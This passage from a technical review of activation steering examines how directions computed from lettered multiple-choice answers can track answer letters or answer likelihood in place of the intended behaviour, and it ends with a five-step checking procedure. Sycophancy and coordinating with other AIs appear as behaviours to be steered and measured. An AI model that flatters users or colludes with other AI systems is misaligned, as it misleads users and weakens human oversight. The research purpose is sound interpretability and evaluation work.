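If the behaviour component has length 1 and the letter component has length 10, the agreement is 0.10. If the behaviour component has length 5 instead, the agreement is 0.45. Agreement can be low even when one direction describes the behaviour perfectly, because the letter makes up most of each difference. To check whether the letter explains a low value, a researcher could estimate $\mathbf{g}$, remove it from each pair's difference and measure the agreement again.

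Im and Li report another way for steering to backfire. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the matching answer, adding the mean difference usually lowered that answer's probability, by 34 percentage points for refusal. That drop is hard to reconcile with the averages over all questions. Refusal averaged 88% after steering, which is possible with so large a drop only if the unsteered model favoured refusal on at most 37% of the questions. But in the test by Panickssery and colleagues, the same model averaged 74% without steering, so it must have favoured refusal on at least 48%. The settings may have differed between the tests, so the direction of this effect is more credible than its size.

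### Testing a letter-derived direction with letters

Most of these experiments compute a direction from answer letters and then judge it by its effect on answer letters. This is circular, because whatever the lettered format adds to the direction can also raise its score. If a share $p_{\text{test}}$ of the test questions have A as the matching answer, the average slope is

$$\beta + (2p_{\text{test}}-1)\,\kappa.$$

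A direction that has no effect on the behaviour ($\beta = 0$) but raises "A" with $\kappa = 0.8$ gets a positive steerability of 0.16 if 60% of the matching answers in the test are A. Training and test questions usually come from the same dataset, so an excess of A in one is likely to recur in the other.

Balancing the test letters removes this false gain from the average slope. Current work still relies on lettered scores. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) scores each question by the probability of the matching answer out of the two choices, whichever letter stands for the behaviour. This credits the matching option in each question, but the average can still include a letter effect if one letter is the matching answer more often.

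Even in a balanced test, a strong pull towards one letter moves averaged probabilities towards 0.5, whether or not steering causes the pull. The sycophancy results of Panickssery and colleagues somewhat resemble this pattern. The smaller model's probability fell from 0.69 to 0.62 when they added the direction and to 0.54 when they subtracted it, and the larger model's also fell in both cases. A letter component in the direction could cause this, but so could any disturbance that made the model less certain. Their MMLU results are some evidence against a strong letter component. On questions with two options and randomised letters, the larger model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering, and between 0.57 and 0.65 with the various directions added or subtracted. A strong pull towards one letter should have brought these figures closer to 0.5, although the unsteered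 figure was already fairly close.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that free text is the setting that ultimately matters. They defend the lettered test on the grounds that A and B consistently had the two highest logits, that earlier work found that lettered and free-text results generally correlate, and that a reply which starts with a letter usually goes on to support that option. These are reasonable grounds for using letters to detect whether steering has some effect, but weaker grounds for comparing its strength across behaviours, because Panickssery and colleagues' lettered and free-text results rank the behaviours very differently.

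Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested the circularity by keeping a direction fixed and changing what the letters stood for. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and NormBank, a dataset that classes behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. When they computed the directions, A always meant taboo, B normal and C expected. They then reassigned the letters, for example so that A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. With that reassignment, a direction towards "expected" should push the model towards A if it follows the meaning, and towards C if it follows the old letter.

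Steering mostly followed the old letter. The score is the log-likelihood of the target label minus that of the label it was contrasted with. Under the original assignment, steering moved the score by 4.63 in the intended direction. After the reassignment in the example, the score measured by the old letters still moved by 3.00, but the score measured by meaning moved by −0.33, slightly the wrong way. Over all five reassignments, the effect ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 measured by the old letters and from −0.97 to 2.18 measured by meaning. The usual test keeps the original assignment, where the letter and the meaning give the same score, so it could not have shown which one steering followed.

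The effect carried over to other sets of labels. When Gao and colleagues replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3, and reordered the rows, a direction that had raised C tended to raise Z or 3, wherever that label appeared in the list. They also checked which changes in activation most affect the differences between the labels' logits. The component found this way had only 15.4% of the direction's squared length but kept 96.3% of the effect. This is why a short leftover component could matter so much in a balanced dataset.

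The experiment tied letters to labels more tightly than balanced CAA does, because each label had the same letter in every training prompt ($p = 1$ in the derivation). Gao and colleagues also took the activations just before the model produced its answer letter, mostly about three quarters of the way through the layers. The tendency to follow the old letter emerged mainly in late layers, and layer 13 of Llama 2 7B is earlier than any depth they compared. The results also varied by task. On a dataset of moral judgements about everyday actions, where they steered in the middle layers, the directions followed the meaning more than the letter. On a dataset of logical relations between sentences, the directions followed the letter overall but the meaning in Qwen. Gao and colleagues also applied the published CAA directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy to open questions, and found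 that lettered and open-ended tests could lead to different conclusions about whether steering had changed the behaviour.

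## Tests of whether these directions follow the behaviour or the likelier answer

A behaviour direction may track the likelier answer instead of the behaviour, even after a researcher removes every trace of the answer letters from it. Suppose the direction comes from pairs of honest and dishonest answers, and the model already favours the honest answer in nine pairs out of ten. The average difference between the two sets of activations then also separates answers that are likely under the model from those that are unlikely. Adding the direction might make the model more honest, or it might only push the model further towards whichever answer it already favoured. When that answer is the honest one, the two effects look the same.

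Yu and colleagues argue for what they call the answer-basin hypothesis, that likelihood explains much of what researchers have attributed to correctness, safety and social bias. The hypothesis is also relevant to answer letters because it starts from a precise account of what a letter's probability measures.

### Answer mass and the probability of a letter

A model can give the same answer in many different replies. Yu and colleagues call the set of all replies that give one answer its basin, and the total probability of those replies is the answer mass. For example, if a model asked for 7 × 8 gives probability 0.5 to replies that state 56 at once, 0.3 to replies that reach 56 after some working, and 0.2 to replies that end with other numbers, the answer mass of 56 is 0.8.

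For an open question like this, a researcher has to estimate the masses by sampling replies and sorting them by answer. For a lettered question, the logits give them directly. If $z_i$ is the logit of the letter that stands for answer $a_i$, then

$$m(a_i) = \frac{\exp z_i}{\sum_j \exp z_j}, \qquad z_i - z_j = \log\frac{m(a_i)}{m(a_j)},$$

where $m(a_i)$ is the mass of $a_i$ and the sum runs over the offered letters. This follows from the point made earlier that a letter's probability is the total probability of every reply that starts with it.

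The result has three conditions:

- Each answer must have its own label, and the label must be a single token.
- The list of answers must be fixed, so an answer that the model would have preferred but that is not on the list has no mass.
- The masses are shares of the replies that start with a valid letter. A model that would refuse 92% of the time still gets masses that add up to one.

The first letter also settles the answer by definition. A reply that starts with "A" and then argues for B counts towards A.

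Under these conditions, the letter's probability exactly measures the model's choice under a single prompt. In the earlier example of a mild preference for $x$ and a larger bias towards A, the mass of $x$ is 0.80 when $x$ is A and 0.35 when $x$ is B. The formula holds exactly in both cases, although the model's choice reverses. To count as a preference, the choice has to stay the same when the letters are swapped, which the result does not guarantee.

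### What the hypothesis predicts

Yu and colleagues make two predictions about activations and one about steering. The first is that the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has answered, reflects how concentrated the masses are. They measure concentration by the sum of the squared masses, which is the probability that two independent replies give the same answer. Masses of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a concentration of 0.54, whereas three equal masses give 0.33.

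The second prediction concerns the last token of an answer. Let $\mathbf{h}(a)$ be the average activation at the end of answer $a$. The hypothesis is that one direction $\mathbf{w}$ works for all questions, so that

$$\log\frac{m(a)}{m(b)} \cdot \mathbf{w}^{\top}\left[\mathbf{h}(a)-\mathbf{h}(b)\right] > 0$$

whenever $a$ and $b$ have different masses. In other words, the likelier of two answers always lies further along $\mathbf{w}$.

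The third prediction is that adding such a direction raises the probability of likelier answers by a larger factor than that of less likely ones. Steering will therefore seem to make the model more accurate when the correct answer is the likelier one, but will favour the error when a wrong answer is likelier.

The main experiments used four base models: Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 4 and 12 billion. The questions came from ARC-Challenge (school science), BBQ (social bias), SafetyBench (judgements about safety) and GSM8K (maths word problems).

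The first prediction held up moderately well. Linear probes trained on 500 questions predicted which of two new questions would have the more concentrated answers with 63% to 78% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On BBQ and SafetyBench, the probes used activations from prompts without the options, so the activations already indicated how concentrated the models' answers would be before the options were included.

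### Probes trained where likelihood and correctness agree or conflict

Correct answers are often also the likelier ones, so a probe that picks correct answers may have learned either property. To separate the two, Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe, always using the correct answer as the positive example. They trained one kind on questions where the correct answer had the largest lead in mass, and the other on questions where a wrong answer had the largest lead. The probes used the activation at the last token of an answer's text, so letters could not influence them directly.

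The researchers then had each probe score the answers to new questions and counted how often the correct answer scored highest. For comparison, they ranked the answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. On ARC-Challenge, BBQ and SafetyBench, the probes trained on likelier correct answers beat this baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, while those trained on less likely correct answers always fell below it. A probe that had learned only correctness should have done well after either kind of training.

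This shows that a probe can learn likelihood even when its labels are about correctness, but it doesn't rule out a separate signal for correctness in the models. By design, the model tends to get the conflicting questions wrong, and it may not have learned their answers. Its activations would then contain little information about correctness for the probe to detect.

The effect was smaller when a tuned model reasoned through problems before answering. Yu and colleagues sampled 128 replies from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to each GSM8K problem and trained probes on the activations at the final number. The probe trained on likelier correct answers picked a correct reply for 78.7% of 188 test problems, compared with 70.7% for the probe trained on less likely correct answers, a difference of 15 problems.

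Another experiment trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers to 100 questions, with the goal of picking the likelier answer in each pair. The table shows how often these probes gave the highest score to the correct answer on ARC-Challenge, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. The "wide gaps" probes were instead trained on pairs of answers with very different masses, which could include correct answers.

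| Model | Average log-probability (%) | Probe trained on wide gaps (%) | Probe trained on wrong answers only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50.0 | 79.4 | 78.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 56.4 | 82.1 | 81.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 55.6 | 73.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.4 | 86.6 | 83.3 |

The probes trained only on wrong answers did almost as well as the others. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a shared direction for likelihood, which identifies the correct answer whenever the model's most likely answer is correct. On SafetyBench, these probes also beat the baseline for all four models, though by 5 to 15 points rather than 14 to 28.

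The result could also mean that the probes learned how well an answer fits the question, since a likely wrong answer is usually plausible. Such probes would also rank the correct answer highest. On factual questions, the two readings are hard to tell apart because a model's probability for an answer is close to its estimate that the answer is correct. They are easier to separate for a behaviour such as sycophancy, where the flattering answer may not be the one the model was going to give.

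### A steering vector whose effect reverses

Yu and colleagues tested steering on the base version of Gemma 3 4B. They computed one direction from 100 BBQ questions and another from 300 SafetyBench questions. The correct answer was the likelier one in all of these questions. For each direction, they subtracted the activations for wrong answers from those for correct answers, again at the end of the answer's text. They then added a small multiple of the direction while the model scored the answers to new questions.

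Steering raised the log-probability of the answer that was already more likely by more than that of the other answer, whether the more likely answer was correct or wrong. The direction and strengths were the same in both cases, so a vector built to favour correct answers favoured wrong ones on questions where the wrong answer had been more likely before steering.

The choice of source questions makes this less surprising. Suppose that correctness contributes $\mathbf{c}$ to the difference between two activations and likelihood contributes $\mathbf{r}$, and that the correct answer is likelier in a share $p$ of the source pairs. As with letters, the average difference is

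$$\mathbf{v} = \mathbf{c} + (2p-1)\,\mathbf{r}.$$

Here $p$ was 1, so the direction contained the whole likelihood component. An even mix of source questions would cancel $\mathbf{r}$ if it were constant. Steering with the direction from an even mix on both groups of test questions would show whether $\mathbf{c}$ is large enough to be useful.

In a related test, Yu and colleagues compared directions from source questions where the correct answer was likelier with directions from questions where it was less likely. In a two-dimensional plot, the two pointed in nearly opposite directions, which is consistent with each having a likelihood component much larger than its correctness component. But the plot used principal components, which keep the dimensions where the data vary most, so it may have left out a correctness component that both directions shared.

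The reversal could also have a more general cause, because a disturbance that made the model more decisive would favour likelier answers whatever its direction. A fair test therefore needs random vectors of the same length. The third prediction also does not fit all the earlier evidence. When Im and Li steered Llama 2 Chat on questions where it already favoured the matching answer, that answer usually became less likely. They used answer letters, a tuned model and different steering strengths, so both results may be right, but likelier answers evidently do not always gain more.

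The steering evidence comes from one small base model and two datasets. The main probing experiments also used base models, and chat training can change which answers are likely. Most of the masses came from lists of answers, because estimating them for open questions adds errors from sampling and from sorting replies. The hypothesis is therefore best treated as a rival explanation to test for each direction, and it is plausible for many of them.

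This distinction may matter most for behaviours that a chat model rarely shows. Before steering, Llama 2 tended to reject answers that favoured coordinating with other AIs, so the direction for that behaviour may partly point towards answers the model is unlikely to give.

### Seven kinds of training prompt

If a direction represents a behaviour, different prompts that bring it out should give similar directions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets. They made seven kinds of prompt by combining one or more of three elements: an opening instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, five worked examples, and an answer already filled in at the end, as in CAA. For the three kinds without a filled-in answer, they took the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before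 the model answered.

All seven kinds shifted the answers the intended way on average, and none was clearly best, even though the directions differed widely, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. The answers to about a third of the test questions shifted the wrong way, and in individual datasets this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

In a longer follow-up posted in February 2026, Braun found that datasets which steered well with one kind of prompt tended to steer well with the others, often with correlations above 0.8. The correlations for individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. Two directions with the same label and the same average effect can therefore help with different questions, which is hard to explain if both represent only the behaviour.

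Both studies tested only answer tokens such as "A" and "B" or "Yes" and "No", so they cannot show which kind of prompt would work best in free text. A direction may still encode the answer letter even when the prompt leaves out the filled-in answer, because the model may already be preparing its letter at the last token of the prompt. The directions that followed the old letter in the experiment by Gao and colleagues came from that token.

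### What predicts reliable steering

Braun also found that as pairs are added, directions settle faster in datasets that are easy to steer. In most datasets, a direction computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with one computed from 500.

Instructions made the differences agree much more, but they did not make steering more reliable. When the answer was not filled in, a direction computed from only ten pairs usually had a similarity above 0.95 with the direction from all the data. An instruction can add the same change to every pair, so high agreement may come from the wording of the prompt and have little to do with the behaviour.

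Braun also trained two standard classifiers to find the direction that best separates the activations. Even in a dataset that was hard to steer, they separated matching from non-matching activations almost completely. We can learn little from this, because he measured the separation on the same 1,000 activations he had trained them on. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can nearly always split 1,000 points perfectly, whatever their labels. The degree of separation is more informative, and it was still lower in datasets that were hard to steer.

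Braun suggests that some behaviours are hard to steer because a single straight direction describes them poorly, but differences in answer mass could also explain this. Yu and colleagues sorted 300 questions from each of two datasets by the difference in mass between the two answers. In Qwen2.5 7B, questions with larger differences in mass had longer activation differences that agreed more closely with one another, and directions built from them steered more strongly. Braun also found longer activation differences in the datasets that were easier to steer. A dataset may therefore steer well because the model strongly favours one answer to each question. To test this, a researcher could select questions with similar differences in mass from every dataset and check whether agreement between activation differences still predicts steering.

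### Directions from free text

The most direct way to keep letters out of a direction is to extract it from written replies. A popular version is the persona vector, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. *Persona Matters* (2026), a study of models that write and score short answers, applies it as follows:

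1. Write one system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) that encourages the trait and another that encourages its opposite.
2. Have the model answer 20 questions under both prompts.
3. Ask a second model to score each reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and keep only replies that score at least 50 on both.
4. Average the activations over all the tokens of each reply.
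5. Subtract the average for one set of replies from the average for the other.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) extracts a direction for altruism. It keeps a question only if the reply given when altruism is encouraged scores at least 50 for the trait and the reply given when it is discouraged scores below 50. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares replies under well-behaved and malicious system prompts, and takes its direction from a classifier trained to distinguish their average activations. The two kinds of reply could also be distinguished at single tokens, so the method can decide at each token whether to steer. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) builds its contrasts from lists of associated words instead of answer letters or written replies.

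These methods avoid letter bias, position bias and errors in symbol binding, since there are no options to label. They also measure the model on the kind of text that people read. But two written replies differ in many more ways than two letters do. Encouraged replies may be longer, more emotional or about different topics, and averaging over hundreds of tokens keeps any consistent difference.

The system prompt is a further confound. The model's activations on a reply can carry information from the instructions before it, so the direction may partly represent having received a certain instruction. The researcher could remove the system prompts and run the finished replies through the model again, but without the malicious prompt, a well-behaved model would assign the malicious reply a much lower probability than the ordinary one. The direction between them could then represent unlikely text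 as well as malice. Extracting the direction with and without the system prompts would show how much the result depends on this choice.

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) notes that a written reply, unlike a lettered answer, has no single natural token at which to measure the activation. Some researchers use the last token, and others use an average. The paper also notes that strong steering often produces garbled text, which a judge may mistake for the behaviour, for example by scoring nonsense as hallucination. If the same judging model selects the training replies and scores the steered ones, its mistakes can affect both, much as letters did when researchers used them for both purposes.

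### How letter-derived directions do in free text

Two studies from 2026 tested CAA directions on open questions. Gao and colleagues used the published directions for Llama 2 Chat at 7 and 13 billion parameters. The median score from three judging models rose by 1.60 for hallucination and 1.11 for sycophancy, but did not rise for refusal. On lettered questions, the refusal score had risen a lot and the sycophancy score had fallen. The judges' scores had a correlation of 0.93 with people's scores on a sample of 180 replies.

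*How Far Can You Steer?* computed new directions for four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. It used lettered questions to choose the layer and strength, then kept both fixed while testing three behaviours on 24 open prompts each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the replies from 0 to 4 without being told which condition each came from. Nobody checked its scores against human scores.

| Behaviour | Direction subtracted | Unsteered | Direction added |
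|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

Sycophancy changed as intended in both studies, so its direction probably captures something real about the behaviour. Adding the refusal direction did not increase refusal in either study. The results for hallucination differ between the studies. In the second, both adding and subtracting the direction raised the hallucination score, so the rise may come from general disruption.

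The second study also compared its directions with shuffled ones, made by reversing each training pair with a probability of one half. On lettered test questions, the real directions raised the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average, and the shuffled ones had almost no effect. The vector's size alone therefore can't explain the increase. But shuffling also cancels any consistent difference in letter or likelihood between the two kinds of answer, so a direction that represented only likelihood would pass the same test.

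### A procedure for checking a direction

No single test covers all of these confounds. A researcher who has computed a direction from lettered answers can check it in five steps:

1. **Balance the letters.** Use every training question in both orders.
2. **Split the training items by letter.** Compute one direction from the items whose matching answer is A and another from those whose matching answer is B, and compare them.
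3. **Extract the direction again without letters.** Use written replies, or activations from before the model has read the options.
4. **Test on free text.** Steer in both directions, and score the replies for coherence as well as for the behaviour.
5. **Test where the behaviour and likelihood conflict.** Report separate results for questions where the matching answer was less likely before steering.

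For the second step, recall that a direction from A-matching items is $\mathbf{b}+\mathbf{g}$ and one from B-matching items is $\mathbf{b}-\mathbf{g}$, where $\mathbf{b}$ is the behaviour component and $\mathbf{g}$ the letter component. Half their sum gives $\mathbf{b}$ and half their difference gives $\mathbf{g}$. If the two components are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two directions is

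$$\frac{|\mathbf{b}|^2-|\mathbf{g}|^2}{|\mathbf{b}|^2+|\mathbf{g}|^2}.$$

This value is close to 1 if the letter hardly matters and 0 if the two components are equally long. With the earlier lengths of 1 and 10, it is −0.98. Since a long component may still have little effect, the researcher should also check whether steering with $\mathbf{g}$ alone changes the answer letters.

The third step needs care, because a low similarity between the old and new directions does not prove that either is wrong. Braun and colleagues found directions almost at right angles that worked about equally well on average. It is better to compare the directions' effects. When Gao and colleagues took the activation at the end of the scenario, before the options, the direction's tendency to follow the old letter fell from 0.218 to 0.004 in probability. That removes the letter effect, but the researcher still has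 to show that some effect on the behaviour remains.

In the fourth step, it helps to include prompts where the behaviour should not appear. *AutoLexSteer* does this for refusal by including harmless requests, since a direction that makes a model refuse them has a wider effect than its name suggests. Having people score a sample of the replies would show whether the judging model is reliable.

The fifth step can reuse the earlier lettered questions. Suppose the slopes are still $\beta = 0.5$ for the behaviour and $\kappa = 0.8$ for the letter A, and one unit of steering also raises the likelier answer by $\lambda = 0.6$ logits relative to the other. The table gives the slope of the logit difference in each of the four possible cases.

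| | Matching answer likelier | Matching answer less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Matching answer is A | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Matching answer is B | 0.3 | −0.9 |

The average of the four cells is 0.5, the effect of the behaviour itself. But if the matching answer is likelier on 90% of the questions, the ordinary average is 0.98, almost twice the true effect, even with balanced letters. With no effect on the behaviour, the ordinary average would still be 0.48.

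The researcher should sort the questions by their unsteered logit differences, averaged over both answer orders so that letter bias does not decide which answer counts as likelier. If the model returns only sampled answers, the researcher should use one set of samples to sort the questions and another to measure the change. Otherwise, chance errors in the sorting would look like effects of steering. Some datasets will have too few questions where the matching answer is less likely, or too few where it is likelier. The researcher then has to write more, because the existing questions are not enough to separate the behaviour from the model's usual answer.
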